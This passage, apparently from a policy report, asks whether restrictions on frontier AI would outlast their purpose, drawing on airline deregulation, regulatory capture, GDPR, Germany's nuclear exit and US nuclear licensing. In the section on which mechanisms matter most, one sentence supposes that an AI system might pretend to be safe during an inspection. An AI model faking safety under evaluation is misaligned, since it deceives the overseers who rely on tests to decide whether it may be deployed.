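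Politicians took little notice until inflation became a national crisis in the 1970s. Altshuler writes that nobody expected regulatory reform to lower prices much across the economy, but that it was one of the few remedies without harmful side effects. It also appealed to conservatives who disliked regulation and to consumer groups that wanted cheaper flights. Senator Edward Kennedy's subcommittee held seven days of hearings, at which only the airlines and the CAB defended the existing system.

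The defenders then began to split. United, the largest airline, endorsed deregulation in 1975 after receiving almost no new routes for eight years. J. Michael Roach, a lawyer at the CAB, had lost faith when the board asked him to write its reasons for awarding a route and told him only which airline had won. He made up the reasons, and the board did not change a word. In 1975 a group of CAB staff, working with Keyes, recommended ending the controls on entry, exit and fares within three to five years.

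The regulator also experimented by letting American Airlines cut some fares by up to 45 per cent and allowing charter airlines to compete with regulated carriers. Alfred Kahn, who became chairman in 1977, planned to move gradually. In *The Theory and Application of Regulation*, Kahn (1986) recalls discovering after some months that partial deregulation "created more problems than it solved". His experience suggests that lifting an AI restriction in small steps could also cause problems, though airline deregulation involved nothing like an overhang problem.

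These events are hard to reconcile with any theory in which organised interests always win. Derthick and Quirk, in *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), studied airlines, trucking and telecommunications, and found that regulatory commissions took the initiative in reform. Notice & Comment's *Remembering Martha Derthick & The Politics of Ideas* quotes their conclusion that "elite opinion converged in support of reform". *What caused airline deregulation* contrasts this with economic theories that explain regulation by who gains from it. The airline case could still have an economic explanation, because the airlines were earning little from their protection. They could not compete on price, so they competed by flying more often with emptier planes, which used up the profits.

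The 1978 law changed the burden of proof too. Previously, an airline had to show that the public convenience and necessity required a new service. Under the new law, a domestic service had only to be consistent with them (U.S. Congress, *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978*, 1978), so applicants no longer had to demonstrate a public need (Kansas State University, *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*). The law also set deadlines. If the board did not make a final decision on a domestic route within 90 days of the initial decision, the initial decision became final.

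Airline deregulation has a serious weakness as a precedent for AI, though. Congress removed controls on competition but kept the controls on safety, and ordered annual reports on whether deregulation had made flying more dangerous. Altshuler notes that the US government expanded health, safety and environmental regulation in the late 1960s and early 1970s, when most of the public favoured it. Restrictions on frontier AI would belong with this kind of regulation. If a ban covered the whole world, reformers would also have no place outside it to point to, as airline reformers had with California. Even with that example, the law came thirteen years after Levine's comparison.

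### Which mechanisms matter most for AI

Legislative vetoes can block the repeal of a restriction only if it is written into a statute, although a treaty creates similar obstacles when its members must agree to end it. The ratchet operates only where a regulator or legislature can keep adding rules. Unequal blame, in which decision-makers are blamed more for harm they allowed than for benefits they blocked, is strongest in government, because a company that refuses to release a useful product loses the revenue and so has a reason to notice the lost benefit.

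An impossible standard of proof can keep any restriction in place, including a company's own pledge, though a company can rewrite its pledge. A company board, a president or an international body can also keep postponing the end of a restriction if it can choose the date. Skills can disappear during any halt that lasts long enough. An overhang of unused computing power depends more on how many developers stop than on the restriction's legal form. If one company pauses alone, little overhang builds up because its rivals use better chips as they arrive.

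The proof problem and the overhang apply especially strongly to AI. An AI system might pretend to be safe during an inspection, which an airline cannot do in the same way. A long restriction might also increase the danger from the first unrestricted system, whereas forty years of airline regulation did not make the first unregulated flight more dangerous. Unequal blame would probably be stronger too, because an official who lifted a restriction too early could share responsibility for a catastrophe. The ratchet may be weaker, because it relies partly on public inattention and AI already receives a great deal of attention. The companies that would bear much of the cost of a ban are also rich and well organised, unlike the scattered losers in Lee's account.

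The restriction most likely to outlast its reason would therefore be a statute that stopped all large training runs until developers proved their systems safe. An agency limit that officials could raise in steps, after tests they had specified in advance, would be much easier to end.

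## Whether leading AI companies would gain from the rules and defend them

A company can lose money to a rule and still want to keep it, if its rivals lose more. Suppose an AI safety law costs every developer it covers $20 million a year in audits, lawyers and testing staff. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $40 million. Some start-ups may sell themselves, stay below the size at which the law applies, or never launch. Incumbents, the firms already established when the rule takes effect, then face fewer competitors. If a legislator later proposes repeal, they have a reason to object and the money to lobby against it.

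In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, and that the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. He thought a powerful industry would prefer rules to cash because new firms would rush in to share a subsidy, while control over entry keeps the gains with existing firms. Oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a new trunk airline since 1938.

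Stigler's evidence was thin. An article in ProMarket calls his statistical work crude and notes that his two case studies covered only state trucking rules and occupational licensing. Airline deregulation also showed that firms protected by regulation can lose that protection. His theory is most useful for identifying who has a motive to defend a rule.

When Bruce Yandle reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, he was surprised to meet industry representatives who feared he would succeed in getting rid of costly ones. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), he explained this using the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws for moral reasons, and bootleggers support them because drinkers have nowhere else to buy alcohol. The two groups need not cooperate. This matters for reversal because the bootleggers can keep defending the laws after the Baptists lose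 interest. If safety researchers decided that a danger had passed, companies that profited from the restriction could keep repeating the researchers' old arguments.

Yandle also listed changes that lead firms to give up their protection, including new technology and unexpected shifts in costs. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, came to expect more profit from computing and satellite markets that regulation closed to it than from the business that regulation protected.

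### What Europe's data protection law did to smaller firms

The best measurements come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that limits how firms use personal data. It took effect in May 2018 and carries fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (*Privacy & market concentration*, 2022) studied the outside suppliers that websites use for advertising, hosting and audience measurement. Throughout 2018 they visited more than 27,000 leading websites with software that appeared to be a user in France, and recorded which suppliers each site contacted.

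One week after the law took effect, websites' use of these suppliers had fallen by 15 per cent. Sites were more likely to keep big suppliers than small ones, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly because Google and Facebook gained share. The rise was the same whether or not a site asked its visitors for consent, which suggests that the websites made the choice and not their users. Site owners worried about fines may feel safer with a well-known supplier.

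Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018. But in advertising, which regulators had scrutinised most, concentration rose by 25.3 per cent in the first week and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. The recovery is hard to interpret because regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided the law was little threat. Use of suppliers had also been growing for years, and the study had no clean comparison group to show what would have happened without the law.

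The effect on new products seems to have lasted longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2 per cent. Few people used the apps that disappeared, but the number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations also fell, by 40 per cent. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

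The figure for disappearances is the weaker result because Google was clearing outdated apps out of its store at about the same time, and the number of apps in Apple's store fell much less. The drop in new apps is more convincing because it happened in both stores. Even so, Janßen and colleagues could not find an unaffected part of the world to compare with. In the year after the law took effect, 42.1 per cent of EU-developed apps left Google's store, while the share for six countries outside the EU ranged from 37.7 to 50 per cent. In 2020, only about 60,000 new apps were still arriving each quarter, compared with roughly 200,000 before the law.

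These studies support the claim that a costly rule can favour large firms and discourage new ones. They give mixed evidence on whether the market stays concentrated, and they do not test whether the firms that benefit then lobby to keep the rule. Johnson and colleagues did find that websites' use of suppliers that help with privacy compliance more than doubled. Those suppliers have an obvious interest in keeping the law, since they would lose customers if it were repealed.

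### Why a regulator might listen to the incumbent

A regulator can favour an incumbent without any corruption. Callander and Li (2024), in *Regulating an Innovative Industry*, model a regulator deciding whether to allow a new technology. The firms know how good their products would be, the regulator does not, and only one firm will win the new market. Entrants earn nothing unless the regulator approves, so they have a reason to recommend approval even if the technology is harmful, and the regulator learns little from them. The incumbent is more credible because it already makes money from the existing market and would not want to lose that income for something worse.

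In this model, the incumbent recommends approval only if it expects to win the new market too. If firms have equal chances and the regulator can approve the technology in only one form, that happens at most half the time with two firms and at most a tenth of the time with ten. A regulator who cares mostly about avoiding harm therefore approves less often as competition grows, even though more competitors make a good product more likely.

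Callander and Li illustrate this with FM radio. In the 1930s RCA, the dominant radio company, told the US regulator that FM would interfere with AM stations and with television. The regulator could not test these claims but restricted FM anyway. Listeners waited well over a decade for FM, a better technology, and RCA was in a position to profit when it arrived.

Companies that benefit from a restriction on frontier AI would be in RCA's position. If officials asked them whether to lift it, they might warn of dangers that were real, exaggerated or simply convenient, and officials would struggle to tell which. But the model assumes that firms can only make claims. It does not apply if they can provide hard evidence or if regulators can run small experiments, so a regulator with good tests of its own would depend less on incumbents' claims.

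*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) describes a race between policymakers, who need time to learn which rules are right, and an industry that gains political power in the meantime. An industry's power depends on the jobs it provides, its public image, its money and where its voters live. Callander's cautionary example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections. Early leaders can also use this power against their competitors by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own methods.

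The race account mostly predicts that rules will be too weak, because the industry becomes strong enough to block them. But it also implies that a ban on a very young industry could be hard to remove because nobody would be rich enough to campaign against it, though frontier AI is well past that stage.

### The dispute over the 2026 proposals

The frontier companies have been unusually willing to propose rules for themselves. OpenAI published a federal framework in June 2026, and Anthropic published its own eight days later. In September, Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown with outside evaluators inside every frontier laboratory. Garekar (2026) reports in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and that Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

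Donald Trump asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. Part of the answer is that, in Yandle's experience, firms sometimes defend expensive rules, though not usually ruinous ones. David Sacks, an investor who shaped much of the Trump administration's AI policy, said that Amodei's call smacked of regulatory capture. Regulatory capture usually means that an industry has influenced policy in a way that harms the public, so showing that a rule would help Anthropic is not enough to prove it. Sacks prefers product liability to an approval regime, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He also thinks the fears are overblown, as CBS News reported in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), so he would probably oppose many of these rules whoever had written them.

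Sacks's most specific complaint is about the computing threshold meant to spare small developers. In October he criticised a draft bill, which he said Anthropic had written, that covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes him as accepting that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that by late November he was arguing that leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold, so the costs would also fall on smaller firms and independent developers.

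This is a reasonable objection to a fixed number. If the price of computing halves every two and a half years, a training run of 10^25 operations will cost a sixteenth as much in ten years, and many more companies will be able to afford one. Raising the threshold as the frontier advances would solve this, but only if somebody is able to raise it. A higher threshold would also still be an obstacle for any company that grows large enough to cross it. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's framework as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and notes that OpenAI has not specified where the threshold would be or who would pay.

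Critics such as Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, want regulation but don't want the companies to design it. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but that his proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require every laboratory to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that evaluators working inside a company would stay independent when the company could offer them several times their salary.

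Karpf worries that the rules would be too weak for the leading companies, while Sacks worries that they would be too burdensome for everyone else. Under OpenAI's framework, the government evaluator could not block a release, a developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline, and federal law would displace state AI laws. Both could be right, because such a framework could demand little of the companies that wrote it and still be expensive for a newcomer. Anthropic's version would constrain Anthropic more, because the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

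That power would create a special problem for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that offers its model only through its own servers can switch it off, but nobody can recall copies from thousands of private computers. If a licence required developers to be able to withdraw a model, it would in effect ban releasing open weights above the threshold. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) describes open source and China as the issues on which Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, have disagreed all year. There is also a safety argument for restricting open releases. An article in Responsible Statecraft notes that users stripped the safety restrictions from one of Meta's open models within days of its release. A rule against such releases could therefore protect both the public and Anthropic's business.

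Another charge is that a joint slowdown would be a cartel. Competitors who agree to hold back their products normally break antitrust law, and The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) includes the complaint that the companies want that law suspended so they can slow down together. A legally enforced halt would let the leading companies save on training, sell their existing models for longer and rely on the government to punish cheating, so they might not want it to end soon. But Karpf notes that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and is citing a potential market of $30 trillion. The company would struggle to justify that figure to investors while selling the same models for a decade.

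### Which firms would lose from repeal?

Large AI companies also spend heavily to oppose regulation. Responsible Statecraft reports that Meta put more than $85 million into a campaign against AI regulation, run through a group whose advertisements called such laws pro-China. The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, argues that the industry also uses the idea of a race with China to resist antitrust and privacy rules. Huang, whose company sells chips that would go unsold in a slowdown, dismisses the risks of AI as overblown. Incumbents may therefore loosen AI rules at least as often as they entrench them.

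These observations are consistent with each other if companies defend rules that mainly burden their rivals and attack rules that mainly burden themselves. One can judge a particular restriction by asking which firms would lose from its repeal and whether they are organised. The answers in this table are predictions based on each group's interests.

| Restriction | Who would lose from repeal | Who would gain from repeal | Likely pressure |
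|---|---|---|---|
| Halt on the largest training runs | Developers just behind the leaders, who can catch up during the halt | Leading laboratories and chip makers | Strong pressure to repeal |
| Licensing with high fixed costs | Licensed companies, auditors and compliance suppliers | Start-ups and open-weight developers | Strong pressure to keep it |
| Release tests that cannot block a release | Testing firms, and large companies if the tests replace stricter state laws | Smaller developers that have to pay for the tests | Moderate pressure to keep it |
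| Limits on chip exports | Domestic AI companies with foreign competitors | Chip makers and foreign developers | Organised lobbies on both sides |

The leading laboratories are therefore more likely to defend a licensing system than a halt, even though a halt sounds more severe. This prediction would be wrong if they came to prefer stability to growth, as a cartel might. It would also change if a long halt shrank the laboratories, because they would be the main lobby for ending it.

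Official records can help show whether leading AI companies gain from a rule and defend it. When an agency proposes to relax a rule, companies submit comments, and their lobbying disclosures give some idea of how much they care. If the largest licensed companies oppose the change while smaller ones support it, the rule is probably protecting the largest from competition. The comments will still understate the case for repeal, because companies that the rule prevented from starting up cannot submit any.

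## Germany's nuclear phase-out and the countries that turned back

Companies do not always try to recover a business they lost to a restriction. German utilities lobbied and sued against the end of nuclear power but now show no interest in reopening their plants, which is one of several reasons Germany's exit is hard to undo.

### A policy that changed direction twice

In 2000 Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the utilities to end nuclear power, and a 2002 law enacted the agreement. According to the IAEA (2013), the law banned new plants and gave each existing plant an allowance of electricity it could still produce, based on an average life of 32 years. Companies could transfer these allowances between plants, so nobody could predict exactly when each plant would close.

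Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition reversed course in October 2010. The Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted 308 to 289 to extend the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. The extension became law in December and lasted about three months in practice.

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Three days later Merkel's government announced a safety review of every German plant and a three-month moratorium, during which the seven oldest reactors had to shut down. An eighth was already out of service. According to BASE, the federal office for nuclear waste safety, an ethics commission then concluded that Germany could give up nuclear power within a decade. On 30 June the Bundestag voted 513 to 79 for a law that cancelled the extension, closed those eight reactors permanently and set a shutdown deadline for each of the other nine.

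Six of the nine reactors had closed by the end of 2021, and the last three were due to follow a year later. After Russia invaded Ukraine and gas ran short, the Bundestag voted 375 to 216 to keep them running until 15 April 2023. They could use only the fuel they already had, according to the federal government's annual report on dismantling, *Bericht nach § 7 des Transparenzgesetzes* (2025).

Parliament had adopted the phase-out, put it off and restored it within a decade. Each reversal needed little more than a new majority, because the reactors were still there and their owners wanted to run them. By 2023 it was no longer certain that the reactors would remain or that their owners would want to run them.

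### What made the last step hard to undo

German law requires the owners to dismantle a closed plant without delay and at their own expense. Permitting usually takes several years and dismantling another 10 to 15. The Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026) reports that the last three reactors received their permits between April 2023 and September 2024. Their owners are now dismantling them.

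Regensburger Nachrichten's *Union will den Rückbau der Atomkraftwerke stoppen* reports that in November 2024 the conservative CDU/CSU, then in opposition, asked for a halt to dismantling so that the next government could decide whether to restart the three reactors. The CDU/CSU won the election three months later but did not impose the halt, and dismantling continued. By May 2026 its members on the economics committee were arguing that there was no point in mourning the exit because dismantling had gone so far, according to the Bundestag's *Wieder in die Kernkraft einsteigen und strategische Fehler korrigieren* (2026).

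The owners also lost the legal right to generate electricity. The government argued in 2022 that restarting the reactors closed the previous December would amount to licensing them as new plants, and that they could not meet the required standard, which was that of the newest European design. KernD (2022), the nuclear industry's association, replied that only the right to produce power had lapsed and that the old operating licence remained in force until the owner received a dismantling permit. If so, parliament could at first have restored the right fairly simply. This probably became harder once the owners had their permits, the last of which was issued two months before the CDU/CSU asked for a halt.

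Some of the damage came before the reactors closed, because people had stopped preparing to run them past their planned closing dates. Social Democrats on the environment committee pointed out that the last three reactors had gone 14 years without a thorough safety review. Owners had stopped ordering fuel, which is made for a particular reactor and can take a year or more to deliver.

The plants also lost staff. In 2025 Isar 2 had about 220 full-time employees and the two reactors at Gundremmingen had just over 400, according to a Bavarian government reply published by BayernSPD. *Der Atomausstieg als strategischer Fehler* (Peters and Klute, 2026) argues for a return to nuclear power but concedes that Germany has largely dismantled its training facilities for reactor operators. It suggests using simulators abroad until the country has its own again.

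In 2017 the utilities paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and the state took over storing and disposing of their waste. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion in compensation for the 2011 law, and they dropped their lawsuits. A company that reopened a plant would have to renegotiate at least some of the terms of these settlements, including who would pay for the new waste.

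In June 2026 a group of former plant managers wrote to the chancellor that a restart was technically feasible. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they acknowledged the present owners had no interest in one under current rules. They thought other investors would come forward if parliament changed the law. At Isar, the operator is already considering uses for the site after dismantling, and ntv's *Der Rückbau von Isar und die Frage* (2026) mentions nuclear fusion as a possibility.

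### What would a restart cost?

KernD has estimated that restarting the most recently closed reactors would take about three years and cost €1–3 billion per plant. The Chicago-based Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a German pro-nuclear group, concluded in June 2026 that Germany could modernise up to 14 reactors. Their timetable assumes that dismantling stops and preparations begin in January 2027. According to a regional motion by Rothweiler and Boutakoglou (2026) of the far-right AfD, Radiant forecasts that restarting Neckarwestheim 2, one of the last three reactors to close, would take 47 months and cost €1.7 billion. It would then return around the end of 2030, more than seven years after it closed.

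*Aktueller Stand des Rückbaus deutscher Kernkraftwerke* (Schmidt, Holm et al., 2026) cites Radiant's estimate that the whole restart programme would cost about €19 billion for 12 gigawatts, or roughly €1,600 per kilowatt, provided that dismantling stops immediately. The Greens object that such estimates come from lobby groups, not the operators, and that a restart would in effect be a new build. They compare it to the French reactor Flamanville 3, whose cost rose from €3.3 billion to €23.7 billion (Bundestag, *Einsetzung einer Expertenkommission zur Prüfung der Wiederinbetriebnahme abgeschalteter Kernkraftwerke*, 2026).

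Flamanville cost about €14,500 per kilowatt, so a restart would still be cheaper if it cost five times Radiant's estimate. But Flamanville is an extreme case, and a new reactor should last longer than a repaired one. Money also might not be enough to make a restart possible. Wolfgang Renneberg, a former head of nuclear safety at the federal environment ministry, argues that these 40-year-old designs cannot control a core meltdown as current standards require, so none could get a licence (Renneberg, 2025). An anti-nuclear group published his opinion. If he is right, a restart would need parliament to accept a lower standard for old plants than for new ones.

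The government has shown little interest in reactivating its closed reactors. In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with the president of the European Commission that Europe's retreat from nuclear power was a strategic mistake, but he called Germany's exit "irreversible". Peters and Klute quote his economics minister, Katherina Reiche, as saying she is interested in small modular reactors but unwilling to return to the old ones. CDU/CSU politicians claimed that reactivation would cost €10 billion, but in July her ministry dismissed the claim as not serious, taz reported.

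In May, two parliamentary committees rejected AfD motions on a restart, with every other party voting against. The votes may overstate opposition within the CDU/CSU, which generally refuses to help pass AfD motions. In April, its parliamentary leader, Jens Spahn, had raised the idea of rebuilding the plants, according to Baden-Württemberg's state parliament (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026). Germany has still not repealed the Atomic Energy Act's ban on licences for new power reactors.

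### How far other countries have got

Other governments have gone further, but changing the law has rarely been enough to bring reactors back.

| Country | Change of course | The reactors | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | Parliament repealed the 2003 phase-out law in May 2025, by 102 votes to 8 | Two of seven may run until 2035; the other five closed between 2022 and 2025 | Repeal |
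| Japan | Restarts under new safety rules since 2015, with no phase-out law to repeal | Fifteen of the 54 that existed before Fukushima had restarted by early 2026 | Resumption and partial recovery |
| Taiwan | The legislature allowed longer licences in May 2025 | The last one closed four days later | Repeal |
| Switzerland | The government proposed in August 2025 to lift a ban on new plants | Existing plants may run while they are safe; one closed in 2019 | Repeal under way |
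| Italy | The government approved a draft law in 2025 to allow new plants | None has run since 1990 | Repeal under way |

In Belgium, two of the five reactors closed in the autumn of 2025, several months after the repeal. Their owner, Engie, had planned for closure and did not want to change its plans. AfD members told the German environment committee in May 2026 that Belgium had since stopped dismantling its closed reactors. If so, Belgium has kept the option of restarting them, which Germany is losing, although somebody would still have to pay for the restarts.

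Taiwan's reform came just before the last reactor's licence expired, too late to keep it running. In a referendum that August, about three quarters of voters supported a restart, but the proposal failed because those votes came to less than a quarter of the electorate. The plant was still intact, and in November the government accepted the state utility's finding that a restart was technically feasible.

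Japan is the best evidence that a long halt can end. After the Fukushima accident almost every reactor went out of service, and from September 2013 to August 2015 none ran. But no law ended the owners' right to operate, and they kept many plants maintained and staffed while they applied for approval under the new rules. In January 2026 the Tokyo Electric Power Company restarted a reactor at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa that had been idle for almost 14 years.

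Even so, nuclear power supplies only about a tenth of Japan's electricity, compared with more than a quarter before the accident. Owners gave up 21 reactors, including those at Fukushima, and others are still waiting for approval or local consent. Keeping a plant on standby kept a restart possible, but owners had to pay for idle plants for years without knowing whether they would run again.

Spain may be the next to change course, and this would be easier there because its reactors are still running. It adopted a plan in 2019 to close them, but parties that favour nuclear power won the election at the end of November, according to Heatmap News' *Europe's Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026). Energy did not decide the election. A new government that acted before the first closure would only need to change the plan and persuade the owners to invest.

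### Was the moratorium the cause?

The seven reactors shut down under Germany's three-month moratorium never restarted, and the moratorium is often cited as a temporary halt that became permanent. However, an organised movement had wanted permanent closures for decades. Protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl in 1975, the Greens entered the Bundestag in 1983, and the Social Democrats adopted a phase-out as party policy in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident.

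The movement also attempted a de facto ban through regulation, years before the law of 2002. Jürgen Trittin, the Green minister who negotiated the first phase-out, told the newspaper Die Welt in 2022 that the Greens had used their positions in two state governments to try to make plants unprofitable by raising safety requirements. Peters and Klute quote the interview.

Merkel's extension had revived street protests before Fukushima. Campaigners had planned a human chain from Stuttgart to the Neckarwestheim plant for 12 March 2011, which turned out to be the day after the tsunami. About 50,000 people took part, according to iiab.live's *Nuclear power in Germany*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Clean Energy Wire (2021) describes the law that followed as reinstating and tightening the earlier phase-out, which would also have closed the last reactors in about 2022.

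The accident still brought the parties in the Bundestag to agree on leaving nuclear power. In 2010 the Bundestag had split almost evenly over the extension, which the Social Democrats and Greens intended to cancel if they returned to power. Eight months later the parties that had passed it voted to cancel it. Most of the 79 votes against the 2011 law came from the Left party, which wanted a faster exit. For several years afterwards no party in the Bundestag campaigned to bring nuclear power back, so an ordinary change of government could no longer reverse the policy as it had in 2010.

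The moratorium was therefore probably the occasion for the phase-out and not its cause, although without it some of the oldest reactors might have run for several more years. An AI pause would be most likely to follow the same course if it began after an accident, an established movement already wanted a permanent ban, and the pause led parties that had opposed a ban to support one. Opponents of frontier AI have had only a few years to organise, but a serious accident could quickly bring them allies, as Fukushima did for the German Greens.

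### What plays the part of the demolished plant in AI

A trained model is a file that its owner can store cheaply for as long as a halt lasts. A data centre can run smaller models or ordinary software in the meantime. Its chips would become outdated within several years with or without a halt. Physically, a pause on large training runs would leave the industry closer to Japan's position than to Germany's.

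A broader ban could do more damage. If it stopped production of advanced AI chips for a decade, manufacturers might convert their factories and specialised suppliers might close. A government could also order companies to delete model weights or destroy chips. Some supporters of a halt might want this to make cheating harder, but it would also make an authorised restart harder.

Germany's reactors were legal to run under their old licences, but probably could not qualify for new ones. An AI company could face a similar problem if its licence expired during a halt. It might have to apply again under standards that regulators had written in the meantime, with no allowance for systems it had already built. If the law suspended the licence instead, the company would still have a licence to resume under.

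AI companies could lose interest in reversing a halt, as the German utilities did. The utilities had other power stations to run, and compensation made it easier for them to give up nuclear power. Google and Meta could also rely on their other businesses during a long halt, and might eventually decide that frontier AI was not worth resuming. OpenAI and Anthropic have much less other business, so they would have a stronger reason to keep asking for the halt to end, provided they survived it.

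## US nuclear licensing and the attempt to loosen it

The United States never banned nuclear power nationally, but companies there almost stopped building reactors. According to Donald Trump's executive order *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of those authorised since have entered commercial operation. In 1973 officials expected nuclear plants to supply 55.8 per cent of American electricity by 2000, according to AI Impacts. The share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s.

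### How the rules added cost and delay

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. Congress saw a conflict of interest and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The change did not in itself delay any project, but the NRC had no duty to get reactors built, so it could expect blame for an accident and very little for a power station that never opened.

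Rule changes during construction did more direct damage. Utilities needed one permit to build a reactor and a second to run it, and many began building before they had finished the design. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama burned through the cables of several safety systems, and the NRC later required owners to separate or shield such cables. A builder who had already installed them had to redo the engineering analysis, pull out finished work, reinstall it and wait for another inspection. Meanwhile the other workers might stand idle, and the utility was paying interest on everything it had spent.

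Another rule required plants to keep radiation "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA). Even if a plant's workers receive only a tenth of the legal maximum dose, the owner must still consider whether more shielding or slower work would reduce it further at a reasonable cost. ALARA relies on the assumption that any dose, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer, so reducing even a very low dose is assumed to have some benefit. Critics add that if a reactor becomes cheaper to build, its owner can afford more precautions, and the regulator can ask for them. The word "reasonably" does set some limit. In 1975 the NRC told designers to add equipment to reduce a plant's releases if it cost less than $1,000 per person-rem (a unit of radiation dose summed over a population) avoided.

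In March 1979 a stuck valve and confused operators led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Little radiation escaped, but the NRC issued no full-power operating licences for more than a year. It then required changes to control rooms, instruments, operator training and emergency plans, including at plants that were nearly finished. Because the emergency plans depended on local governments, some of those governments gained something close to a veto. Suffolk County in New York decided that nobody could safely evacuate the area around the new Shoreham plant and refused to take part in planning. The plant cost about $6 billion and never operated commercially.

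Delay is expensive because builders pay interest on the money they borrow. The table shows what a utility would owe when its plant opened if it borrowed a total of $2 billion in equal installments at the end of each year of construction.

| Construction time | At 5 per cent interest | At 10 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $2.2 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 14 years | $2.8 billion | $4.0 billion |

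The longer construction time alone adds $0.6 billion and the higher interest rate alone adds $0.2 billion, but together they add $1.8 billion. Because the combined effect is larger than the two separate effects added together, nobody can neatly divide the total between the regulator who caused the delay and the central bank that raised the rate. This is one reason people have argued for so long about what ended American reactor construction.

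### How much of the rise did regulation cause?

According to AEI, a conservative research institute, American plants completed in the 1960s took 40 to 60 months to build, but by the late 1970s the same types of reactor routinely took 150 to 200. Costs reached nearly $11,000 per kilowatt, in 2010 dollars, for reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident. *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, published by the Breakthrough Institute, a pro-nuclear research group, attributes the end of American nuclear construction to the delays and costs that followed the accident.

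The evidence for this view comes from *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016), which compares the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. The United States was an outlier. Costs rose much less in many other countries, and in South Korea they fell. The technology therefore does not make rising costs inevitable.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, rejected much of this. The South Korean figures came from the country's nuclear utility, and nobody independent had audited them. Lovering and her co-authors had also used overnight costs, which leave out interest and therefore much of what a delay costs. Koomey and colleagues accept that the accident raised costs, but note that 40 per cent of American cancellations came before it. Overnight costs had also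 risen by 190 per cent among the 48 reactors started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident, according to the Cato Institute.

These figures show that Three Mile Island was not the only cause, but they don't rule out regulation, because the number of rules was already growing quickly before 1979. In 1971, for example, a federal court ordered the Atomic Energy Commission to review each plant's environmental effects more thoroughly, which delayed licences for many months.

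Falling demand growth probably explains many of the early cancellations. American electricity use had grown by about 7 per cent a year, fast enough to double in a decade. After the oil shock of 1973 growth fell to roughly 3 per cent, so utilities had ordered far more power stations than they needed. They eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. Interest rates also rose, and in 1981 even the US government was paying more than 15 per cent on new ten-year bonds.

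Some utilities also managed their projects badly. A group of public utilities in Washington State started five reactors, finished one, and defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds in 1983. Cheap natural gas, sometimes cited as another cause, mainly explains why companies did not start building again after 2008.

*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) is the most detailed attempt to trace the spending. It found that across 107 American plants, construction costs rose by a factor of about 2.15 with each doubling of the country's total nuclear capacity. Three of the four most widely built designs were cheapest the first time they were built, although engineers normally expect a design to get cheaper with repetition.

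Eash-Gates and colleagues then split the cost of one standard design into 61 accounts and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs, such as engineering services, supervision and temporary buildings, made up 72 per cent of the increase. MIT News described safety regulation as only one of numerous factors in the overruns. But according to the government database behind the 72 per cent figure, indirect costs rose partly because of new safety rules, rework as designs changed to meet them, and managers' preoccupation with inspections, as well as poor preparation and low morale. The accounts don't show how much of the increase came from regulation, because a supervisor's salary is recorded the same way whether the supervisor is correcting a builder's mistake or documenting a weld for an inspector.

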